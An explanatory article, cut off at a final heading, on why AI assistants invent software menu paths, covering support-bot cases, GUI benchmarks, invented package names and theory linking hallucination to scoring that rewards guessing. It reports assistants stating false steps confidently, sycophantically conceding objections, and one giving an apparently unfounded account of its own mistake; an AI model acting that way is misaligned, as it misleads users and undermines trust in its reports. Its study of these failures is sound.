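# Why AI assistants invent menu paths, and whether they can know and say when they are unsure

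## What happens when an assistant invents a menu path?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Many of those questions are about other software, such as how to enlarge the text on a screen or where to switch off location sharing. A useful answer usually contains a menu path, the sequence of menus, tabs and buttons that leads to a function, such as Settings, then Privacy, then Location. Sometimes the path does not exist, although the answer reads just like a correct one. If the user objects, the assistant may withdraw the path at once, which leaves the user wondering why it gave it.

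In October 2025, Tiernan Ray of ZDNET (2025) asked OpenAI's support bot about a fault in the company's ChatGPT app, which froze whenever he enlarged its window on his iPad Pro. The bot suggested force-quitting and reinstalling the app. When neither worked, it told him to report the bug from inside the app, through an item for reporting a problem or sending feedback that it said was usually under Account or Help. The app had no such item. It did have a Report command in a menu at the top right of each chat, but that command is for flagging content such as violence or criminal activity.

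Ray pointed this out. The bot thanked him, agreed that he was right, and stated that the app let users report only individual messages or chats. He then described the fault again by email. The automated replies recommended the same missing item, and when he protested they conceded the point a second time. A human spokesperson for OpenAI finally confirmed that the company had no dedicated bug-reporting portal for users of the app. (ZDNET's parent company had sued OpenAI over copyright that April, as Ray disclosed, but the confirmation came from OpenAI itself.)

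The correction was accurate, so either the bot could have given the right information from the start, or it deferred to the user and happened to be right. The transcript alone is not enough to tell which.

Software makers may learn of an invented function only from the users who go looking for it. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025) described months of puzzling uploads to Soundslice, his company's website for reading and practising sheet music. The site turns photographs of printed music into playable notation, but its error logs were filling with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice had never supported that format and, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* noted, had never advertised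 that it did. Holovaty tried ChatGPT himself and found it telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played. The company considered adding disclaimers but built the importer instead. This made true an answer that had been false for months, so anyone who grades such answers needs to know the date and the version of the product.

Most users have no developer reading the logs. In a post from the software company Panic, the writer describes looking for settings to change the look of WordPress email newsletters. WordPress's support bot confidently named two settings, and he hunted for them and began to doubt his own sanity before the support team replied that neither existed. He suggests that this felt worse than getting no reply at all.

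This self-doubt is reasonable, because a user who asks for a path does not know the menus. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people work on PowerPoint and Excel tasks with two assistants built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. One assistant also drew on the software's documentation and advised users on how to phrase requests. Its answers were more accurate, but the participants did not notice the difference. Many followed wrong instructions exactly, and the group finished few tasks. The sample is small and today's models are better, but the finding about users is probably less dated than the one about GPT-4.

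The problem is familiar enough that the security software company Trend Micro has a help page on it. The page lists four warning signs that an assistant's troubleshooting advice is fabricated. The first is a menu, feature or setting that the user cannot find in the product. The others are vague steps, no mention of official support or documentation, and a fix more drastic than the problem warrants. Trend Micro also advises users to stop as soon as one step doesn't match the screen, since the remaining steps probably rest on the same false premise. The advice is sensible, but the page includes no data on how well the signs work, and users can notice the first sign only after they have searched for the missing item.

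### Four kinds of wrong path

These cases differ in what exactly was false, and the difference decides how much time the user loses.

An invented setting is a control the product does not have, like the two in the WordPress case, so the user won't find it no matter how many menus they search.

An assistant does less harm when it names a real setting but puts it in the wrong place. In Windows Central's *I've tried Copilot Vision*, Mauro Huculak, a longtime writer of Windows guides, shared his screen with Copilot and asked how to change the default font in Notepad. Copilot sent him to the View menu. The font setting is on Notepad's settings page, which opens from the Edit menu or from a gear button at the top right. Copilot eventually found it by elimination, and a user who knows the setting exists might do the same without help.

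A path that is wrong for one user may be correct on another version or platform. OpenAI's instructions for reporting a shared ChatGPT link, for instance, give separate steps for the iPhone and iPad app and for Android. An assistant that does not know which device the user has can repeat either set accurately and still be wrong. Copilot replied that it had made its Notepad mistake by confusing two versions of the program, but Huculak could not remember any version with the font settings under View, so that explanation may also have been unfounded.

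An assistant can also make false claims about what a product can do. In the Soundslice case, the user could create an account and upload a file exactly as ChatGPT described, but the site could not read the file. In Ray's case, the assistant invented a menu item for a function that was also missing. When the function is missing, perfect knowledge of the menus would not make the answer correct, so the assistant has to be able to say that the product cannot do what the user wants.

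Some bad answers fit none of these descriptions. In November 2025 Microsoft published an advertisement in which a YouTuber asked Copilot to make the text on his screen bigger. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* reports that Copilot guided him to the Scale option in the display settings and recommended 150%, which was already selected. He ignored the recommendation and chose 200%. Every control Copilot pointed to was real and in its proper place, so a test that counted only non-existent menu items would have found no fault. But Scale enlarges everything on the screen, and Windows has a separate control for text alone, under Accessibility > Text size. Microsoft deleted the advertisement after users and reporters pointed this out, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Copilot ad deleted after realizing Copilot made mistakes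 in the demo* (2025). When the site's staff tried the same request, Copilot fumbled at first and later gave the right suggestions. An AI-generated answer posted on a Microsoft-run forum in June 2026 lists Text size first and scaling second, which seems the right order for that question.

None of this shows how often assistants get menu paths wrong, because people write about the failures that annoy them and rarely about the directions that worked.

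### How a model writes a path

Each of these assistants uses a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model does not check the menu at any point in this process unless someone has connected it to a source it can consult.

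Suppose the answer so far runs "To report a bug, open". A model might give "Help" a probability of 50%. With "Help" in place, it might give "Report a Problem" 60%, "Send Feedback" 25% and everything else the remaining 15%. (The figures are made up, and each label would really take several tokens.) The probability of the whole path is the product of the steps:

P(Help, then Report a Problem) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

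Once "Help" is in the text, the model continues the path from a Help menu, whether or not the app has one. The wording also doesn't show the 0.3 probability, because the model would state a path with a probability of 0.99 in the same flat imperative.

The remaining 0.7 is split between other ways of phrasing the same advice and different advice, so 0.3 also doesn't mean a 30% chance that the item exists. Researchers have ways of separating rephrasings from different advice, but the raw number combines them.

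The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection that includes software manuals and code, as Khurana and colleagues note. After each wrong prediction, the numbers inside the model are adjusted slightly. Many apps have a "Report a Problem" item, so the phrase is a good guess for an app that the collection barely covers. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training. They show it examples of good replies and reward it for replies that people or automatic graders prefer, and it learns to answer questions directly and in a helpful tone.

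An ordinary conversation does not change the trained model, which is probably why Ray's correction in the chat did not stop the emails. When he tested the bot again later, it said at the start that the app had no way to report a bug, and asked for a description to pass on to the developers. OpenAI might have made this improvement by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or giving it a better document to read.

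### Confidence, abstention and retraction

Most papers call what happened to Ray hallucination. Confabulation is more exact because it means stating specific, plausible, false details as if known. "Open Help, then Report a Problem" is a confabulation if the app has no such item. Holovaty understandably wrote that ChatGPT was "outright lying" about his product, but a lie requires the speaker to know better. Whether a model knows better in any sense is a question for experiment.

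Answering that question requires distinguishing two kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is how likely the answer is to be right, judging by the model's own probabilities or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Stated confidence is the certainty that the words convey, through a number or a phrase such as "I think". The two can differ. For example, a model's internal signals might give a path a 40% chance of being right while the sentence on the screen expresses no doubt. A model can also express doubt about the wrong thing. The bot told Ray that the item was usually under Account or Help, which a reader would take as uncertainty about where the item was, when the bot should have expressed doubt about whether the item existed.

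Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If an assistant gives a hundred menu paths at 80% confidence and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty are right, it is overconfident. Calibration doesn't measure how much the assistant knows. An assistant that gave every path 30% confidence and was right about three in ten would be perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

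Anthropic tells Claude to abstain, meaning to decline to give a specific answer, when users ask how to do things in the Claude app. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the standing instructions that accompany every conversation in the Claude apps. In the April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude should answer such questions by saying that it doesn't know and pointing the user to the support site. The stated reason is that Claude has no access to the product's documentation, which may have changed. The programmer Simon Willison read the same instruction in an earlier version as a way to discourage the model from hallucinating details about itself. The rule is blunt because it depends on the topic of the question and not on the model's internal confidence, so Claude should decline even where it would have given the right path.

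An assistant retracts an answer when it acknowledges that the answer was wrong, whether unprompted or after an objection. "You're right, there is no such item" is a retraction. It is weak evidence that the item doesn't exist, because an assistant that gives way to every objection will also withdraw a correct path when the user has overlooked the button. *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026) still lists a habit of agreeing with the user, along with made-up sources. A retraction is informative only to the extent that the assistant withdraws wrong paths more readily than right ones.

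### Four replies to one question

Ray asked where to report a bug in the iPad app. An assistant that was unsure of the answer could have given any of the following replies.

| Kind of reply | Possible wording | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare path | "Open Help, then Report a Problem." | That the item exists. If it is missing, the user has no reason to suspect the answer before suspecting themselves. |
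| Path marked as uncertain | "Many apps have this under Help, then Report a Problem, but I'm not sure this one does." | Where to look first, and that a short search is enough. |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether this app lets you report bugs. OpenAI's support site should say." | That the assistant has no answer worth trying, and where one might be. |
| Offer to check | "I'm not sure. Shall I look it up in OpenAI's help pages?" | That an answer with a source behind it is available for a short wait. |

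Giving a path but marking it as uncertain is useful only if the assistant does so selectively. If it adds "I'm not sure" to every path, including the ones it almost never gets wrong, the user can't tell which paths to doubt. Declining to give a path spares the user a fruitless search but also withholds any guess that would have been right. An assistant can check a path only if it has retrieval, which means fetching documents such as a product's help pages for the model to use in its answer. Without it, an offer to check would itself be a false claim about what a product can do.

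The best reply to Ray would be that the app has no bug-reporting function. The table omits this reply because an unsure assistant could not honestly have given it. It is a definite claim about the product, and it can also be wrong. "I don't know of one" sounds similar to "there isn't one", but a user should stop looking only after being told the second.

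## How much do language models know about software interfaces?

An assistant that cannot look up a menu path has to rely on what its model learned in training. Researchers have mostly measured this knowledge by showing a model a screen and asking about it. OpenAI's support bot had a harder task when it told Ray where to report a bug, because it had to produce the path from a written question alone.

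### Recognising controls and recalling them

The broadest of these tests is *GUI Knowledge Bench*, by Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), first released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026. GUI stands for graphical user interface, meaning a program's windows, menus and buttons. The test has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms: Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web. Each question comes with at least one screenshot, and the model chooses its answer from a list. If the question is about a particular button, a red box marks it.

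The table shows how o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored on each kind of question. Its overall score of 73.3% was the highest of the twelve models that Shi and colleagues tested. The last column comes from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026), a report on GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces.

| What the model has to choose | o3, % correct | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, % correct |
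|---|---|---|
| Whether a control is on, off, disabled or selected | 83 | 77 |
| What a marked button or icon does | 84 | 93 |
| What an element's position means, such as which city is the departure | 88 | 86 |
| Which screen will follow a given action | 75 | 71 |
| Whether a click, a drag, a key press or something else changed the screen | 76 | 74 |
| The details of that action, such as where the click landed | 46 | 64 |
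| Whether a series of screenshots shows a finished task | 69 | 73 |
| The right order for steps that the question supplies | 95 | 89 |

o3 could score 95% on ordering steps without being able to write them itself. A model that would never have thought of opening the View menu can still work out that this comes before clicking an item inside it. The 46% doesn't mean that o3 gets most menus wrong either. In some of those questions, the model sees the screen before and after a click and has to pick the exact spot from several close together. Others depend on the direction of a drag or a typo in the text that the user entered.

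Shi and colleagues also discarded questions that a small model could answer without the screenshot. This makes sense in a test of reading screens, but it probably removed many questions like those users ask assistants, such as which menu holds a well-known setting.

A side experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing recall. For the questions about controls, their states and their layout, the researchers kept the screenshots but removed the answer options. Accuracy fell from 85% to 55–57% for o3, from 85% to 52–55% for GPT-5-Chat and from 79% to 47–49% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending on which of three models graded the answers. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of recalling and wording an answer without options, and they regard the underlying knowledge as unchanged. But a user who asks where a setting is needs the assistant to recall it. Some of the drop may also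 come from graders rejecting correct answers in unexpected words, so it is only a rough measure of how much harder recall is.

Some evidence suggests that o3 could write useful steps of its own. The researchers had it write plans for a set of computer tasks and gave them to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that operates software by clicking and typing. The small model's success rate rose from 24.8% to 30.8% with o3's plans, compared with 28.2% with plans written by people. The researchers did not count the false steps in o3's plans, and a model that can see the screen may be able to work around them.

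A model can fail a task because it lacks a single fact about the interface. When UI-TARS had to add a note to a document, it kept inserting comments and text boxes instead. It completed the task once the researchers told it that the View menu opens the notes pane.

Models can also make false statements about software when they are shown the screen. In one question, o3, GPT-5-Chat and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say whether a series of screenshots showed someone removing the Freeform app from the Dock, the row of icons on a Mac's screen. The user had removed a different app, but all three models answered yes, and two added that Freeform was gone from the Dock.

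The original test covers only models from 2025 and earlier. GUI-Owl's results suggest that training on interfaces improves some kinds of knowledge more than others. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 62% on questions about the details of actions, compared with 52% for the general model of the same size in the family its developers started from. GUI-Owl's training data included descriptions of how a screen changes after each action, which is close to what those questions test. Even the larger GUI-Owl scored below o3 on ordering steps.

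Later tests use newer models but measure recall even less directly. *EvoGUI* (2026) tests whether models understand how one screen leads to another. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 60.4% on a scale where random guessing scores zero, and neither a model's size nor its general ability reliably predicted its score. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 operated real applications through their screens and passed between 42.9% and 88.2% of the tasks, depending on the category. Such an agent can open a menu and read it, so its success doesn't show that it already knew the path. Today's models probably recall more menus than o3 did, but these results don't show how many more.

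### When people follow the steps

Khurana and colleagues tested written instructions directly, so their 2024 experiment is more relevant to menu paths than the newer screen tests. Each participant attempted two tasks with plain GPT-4 and two with the version that drew on the software's documentation. The tasks included building an animated project timeline in PowerPoint and predicting sales from income in Excel. The experimenter, in consultation with the other authors, scored the instructions against a correct sequence of steps.

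| Average score | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the instructions, PowerPoint | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of the instructions, Excel | 45% | 65.7% |
| Share of the task completed, PowerPoint | 35% | 45% |
| Share of the task completed, Excel | 40% | 55% |

Plain GPT-4 often referred to features that did not exist. The version with documentation did so less often, but it still invented some and did not always give a function's menu location. Only five participants used its advice on phrasing requests, so the documentation probably accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy.

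None of the 16 participants finished any task with either assistant. The gains in completion were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

One participant asked plain GPT-4 how to make a shape move down a slide and back up, "almost like a zigzag". GPT-4 told the participant to go to the Animations tab, click Add Animation, choose More Motion Paths, and scroll down to select the zigzag option. Khurana and colleagues report that PowerPoint had no such option, though this may not be true of editions other than the one the participant used. The label probably came from the participant's request, and the model put it in a list where an option of that name would belong.

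This participant could not find the item, wondered why "all the burden" of finding it had fallen on the user, and said, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI." Another assumed that the steps were correct and blamed a lack of practice with Excel. Ten of the 16 participants could not match wrong instructions to the menus they saw and came away with a mistaken understanding of the software. Only three recognised that an assistant sometimes makes false statements.

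After the PowerPoint tasks, 14 participants said they trusted the assistant that had documentation, while four said they trusted plain GPT-4. There was no significant difference for Excel. Participants who explained their trust tended to mention the neat, step-by-step format, which a false menu path can also have.

### Invented package names

Checking whether a menu item exists usually takes a person with the right version of the product. Models make a similar mistake in programming, but there a computer can check for it automatically. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that aren't in any registry. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

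*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues had run on 2024 models. In the original experiment, commercial models invented 5.2% of the software packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. Churilov gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and they invented between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one open model among them did about as well as the others. The lowest rate barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the original experiment to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

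These percentages are not estimates for menu paths, which may be harder because labels change more often than package names. A path also contains several labels. If each label had a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a path of three labels contained at least one invention would be:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

If errors were independent, a model that was right about 95% of labels would still get a three-label path wrong about one time in seven. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a wrong first menu makes the later labels more likely to be wrong.

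How often a model invents names also depends on the question. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a programmer's own computer. Invented packages appeared in 0 to 10% of responses to routine requests and in 40 to 73% of responses to prompts designed to elicit them. A user who asks where to find a function that the product lacks is accidentally writing a similar prompt. The study didn't measure invented menu paths, but assistants may do much worse on such questions than their average accuracy suggests.

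Even an automatic check can be wrong. Churilov's earlier versions put the rates at 4.6% to 6.1%, about a quarter too high on average, mainly because they counted some correct code as invented. A package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code, as when programmers install "opencv-python" but write "import cv2". A test of menu paths can likewise count a real button as invented when an assistant describes it in words other than its label.

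Whether a name counts as invented also depends on when the model suggested it. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were real packages about six months later, because somebody had registered them in the meantime. Churilov still counted these as inventions, since they did not exist when the models suggested them. The Soundslice importer would likewise count as an invention in any answer given before it existed.

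### Steps that exist but are wrong

Checking that each item exists would not catch every bad instruction. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, June 2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about repairing phones and computers and recovering data. Experienced technicians wrote reference answers, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the responses from 1 to 5.

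GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it scored higher for completeness than for correctness. On computer repair in English it averaged 4.6 for completeness and 3.4 for correctness. The gap was similar for the 17 questions about operating systems and software, the category nearest to menu paths, where it scored 4.6 and 3.5. The grader saw the technician's answer when judging correctness, but only the question and the response when judging completeness, much like a user who does not know the right answer. Part of the gap may come from this difference, but the scores also show that an answer can look thorough and still be partly wrong.

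Many of the wrong steps were real actions recommended at the wrong time. In data recovery, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended disk repair tools before the user had copied the drive, which can destroy the files the user wants back. It also suggested recovery software before ruling out a physical fault. For computer problems, it tended to give long checklists that didn't show which step to try first.

The study does not count invented steps, and most of its questions are about hardware. Instructing the models to be direct and to "work with the information given" may also have made some answers worse. Each model had only one reply, so it could not ask which device the user had before answering.

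### Why interfaces invite confabulation

Menu labels follow conventions, which help a model guess correctly but also make its wrong guesses sound plausible. The best evidence for this comes from package names. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests two causes. Models may extend naming conventions too far. For example, Ember, a toolkit for building websites, has components with names such as "@ember/service" that look like separate packages but come only inside the main one. Many models may also learn from the same tutorials, some of which use informal names. The zigzag option and the missing bug-report item would both fit these explanations, but Churilov did not test either explanation, and applying them to menus is a further inference.

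The right answer to a menu question can also depend on the version of the product. Six of Khurana's participants suspected that the assistant had ignored which version they were using, and one complained that they couldn't find a button it had named. The participants were guessing at the cause, and some of the missing buttons may not have existed in any version.

Old instructions probably make this worse, because they stay online after a company redesigns its menus. If, for example, 900 web pages gave the old path to a setting and 100 gave the new one, a model that learned equally from all of them and did not know the user's version would favour the old path by about nine to one. In practice, developers do not weight all pages equally. A model could also combine a menu from the new version with an item from the old one, producing a path that no version ever had. If the redesign came after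 the model's training, the new path would not be in its training text.

Package names are a partial parallel. The models Churilov tested recommended 14 npm packages that had disappeared from the registry before the test. The models may have learned these names from old tutorials, or they may have produced them by following naming conventions.

Translation is another source of error. A model may translate a setting's English label sensibly, but the software company may have chosen a different word. This too is an inference, but models do give worse technical advice in some languages. In the repair study, the average correctness score for computer advice across the six models was 3.0 in English and 2.6 in Bangla. The same model graded both sets of answers, and it may be less reliable in Bangla.

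Account types probably cause similar trouble. A company can reserve a setting for paying customers, and an employer can hide one from its staff, so a path that works for the person who wrote the instructions may fail for the person following them. Users often don't mention their account type, and the model then can't determine it unless the assistant can see the account.

Some products may have little public text for a model to learn from. Rahman and colleagues found that models gave generic or incomplete advice about repairing Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition system. They suggest this is partly because Apple controls the diagnostic software and repair documents. Business software with manuals behind a login may have the same problem. A theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text gives a more general reason to expect errors on rarely documented settings. A model can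 still produce a path for a poorly documented product, because its training text describes the menus of many others.

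## Why does training leave models guessing?

The theorem about facts that appear only once is part of a broader explanation of hallucination by four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining produces a model that states some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. They also argue that post-training fails to remove the habit because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove the claim about pretraining, but the evidence for the claim about post-training is less direct, since that claim depends partly on how companies choose between models.

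### Using a model to judge statements

Anyone who can read a language model's probabilities can use it to classify statements as true or false, by choosing a cut-off and accepting as true only the statements with a higher probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier does badly, the model must also write many false statements.

They start with a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p that contains no errors. The model is another distribution, p̂, over the same statements. To test the classifier, they draw half of the statements from p and half at random from the errors. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. This is the probability each error would have if the model wrote only errors and chose evenly among them. Theorem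 1 then states:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when a question has few right answers and many wrong ones.
- δ compares two totals: the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off, and the probability that the training distribution gives to those same statements. δ is the size of the difference.

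The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. One is accepting an error, which happens when the model's probability of writing that error is above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model's probability of writing a wrongly accepted error is more than twice that error's share of the test.

The classifier wrongly rejects any valid statement at or below the cut-off. Such statements have half as much weight in the test as in the training distribution. The model gives everything at or below the cut-off the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that total can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

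For example, suppose the statements are all the possible birthdays of 1,000 people, and the model has seen none of the true dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. With nothing to go on, the model gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects everything. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid statements, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero:

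err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

In the newsletter post *Why language models hallucinate*, Abbott objects that developers train these models to write fluently, not to tell valid statements from invalid ones. This is a fair description of pretraining, but the theorem does not assume that models are trained to make that distinction. The classifier only applies a cut-off to the model's own probabilities, so the bound also holds for a model that learned only to write fluently.

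The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the statements above the cut-off too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text, and training pushes the model towards such improvements. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that doesn't require knowledge, as the birthday example shows.

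A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict its training text very badly and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The two results seem compatible, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, which would presumably include an abstention. An assistant could still avoid inventing menu paths by saying when it doesn't know one, even though it can't know them all.

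### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

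err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. In the paper's example, which leaves out the correction terms, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data. With δ at zero, the full formula gives a minimum of about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million, so the simple rule is suited to very large training sets.

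The model may have memorised all the once-mentioned birthdays, but their number indicates how many birthdays the training data missed. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions are of people who appear only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. For a person the model has never seen, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the true date as if it were drawn at random after training ended, so nothing the model learned could depend on it.

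The model could still abstain for the people it has never seen. But pretraining teaches it to abstain as often as the writers of its training text do, and they abstain when they lack a fact themselves, not when a future model will lack it. Adding more "I don't know" to the text would therefore not solve the problem. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, gave an earlier version of the bound that did not cover questions or abstentions. The newer paper adds both and reports that a follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted link between hallucination and the singleton rate.

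### Are menu paths more like capitals or birthdays?

Kalai and colleagues did not study menus, so applying their results to menu paths is an inference. They note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. The path to a phone's Wi-Fi settings is probably similar, since thousands of help pages repeat it. An export option in a small accounting program may appear in one manual or none, so it is probably more like an obscure person's birthday.

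Menus follow conventions, so they are easier to guess than birthdays. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of apps with a bug-report item put it under Help and the rest are split evenly among nine other menus. A model that has never seen an app's menus but always answers "Help" will be right 70% of the time. If it picks menus at random in proportion to these frequencies, it will be right about half the time. A guessed birthday is right once in 365 times. The singleton bound assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be right, so it probably overstates the error rate for rare settings.

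Conventions don't help much when the product lacks the function, because knowing where apps usually put their bug-report item doesn't tell you whether this app has one. The training text probably doesn't help much either, because people write instructions for functions that exist and seldom publish a page about a missing one. Theorem 1 doesn't help with this yes-or-no question, because |V|/|E| equals 1 when there is one right answer and one wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove separately for multiple choice that, with two options and no abstention, a model's error rate is at least the lowest classification error that any model of its type could achieve.

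Repetition in the training text doesn't guarantee correct answers. Book and article references appear on many web pages, so the singleton bound predicts few errors, but models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Networks may be worse at storing menus too. Real training text also contains mistakes, which the theorems exclude, so actual error rates may be higher than the bounds.

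The theory also leaves out errors that depend on something the user did not mention. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones but means landlines. A menu question that doesn't name the device or version has the same problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on general questions that lacked a necessary detail. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail first.

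### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several methods do reduce hallucination. They argue that progress is slow because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, its expected scores are:

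Guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Abstain: 0

Across 1,000 such questions, guessing earns about 300 points and produces about 700 false answers, while abstaining earns no points. Under this grading, a guess has a higher expected score than an abstention whenever it has any chance of being right. This is still true when an assistant has searched a product's help pages and found nothing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. According to the paper, developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, and so favour models that guess. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much these choices affect hallucination.

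In one kind of post-training, grading directly shapes the model: developers give it problems with checkable answers and reward it for each correct one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which proposes a penalty for wrong answers, describes the standard version without a penalty as "always-answering". This version rewards lucky guesses, as the tests do.

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025.

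| Benchmarks | How they score an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Same result as the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or same result as the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Whether the text follows the instructions | None |
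| SWE-bench | Whether the code passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions assign a score of 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations. A model grader may also mark some confident wrong answers as correct.

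The survey is small, and the authors chose which leaderboards to include. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics or programming, where abstention matters less than in questions about facts. But the benchmarks were influential, and developers quoted many of them when announcing models. Some reporting has since changed. The Nature version mentions Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks themselves to use open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions will be scored.

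A test of two OpenAI models illustrates how guessing affects a ranking. For the Nature version, the researchers ran GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, then repeated the test with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
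| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the original test, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower original score was not evidence of less knowledge. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so abstaining was better for most purposes.

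The comparison also somewhat weakens the incentive argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained often and scored lower on accuracy than an older model, so accuracy can't be the only factor in which models get released.

Models don't always guess. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o could abstain, and did so half the time when its confidence was about 77%. A model that only maximised right answers would never have abstained. This behaviour may not carry over to questions about where a setting is, because users who ask them seldom mention that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

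### Do raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

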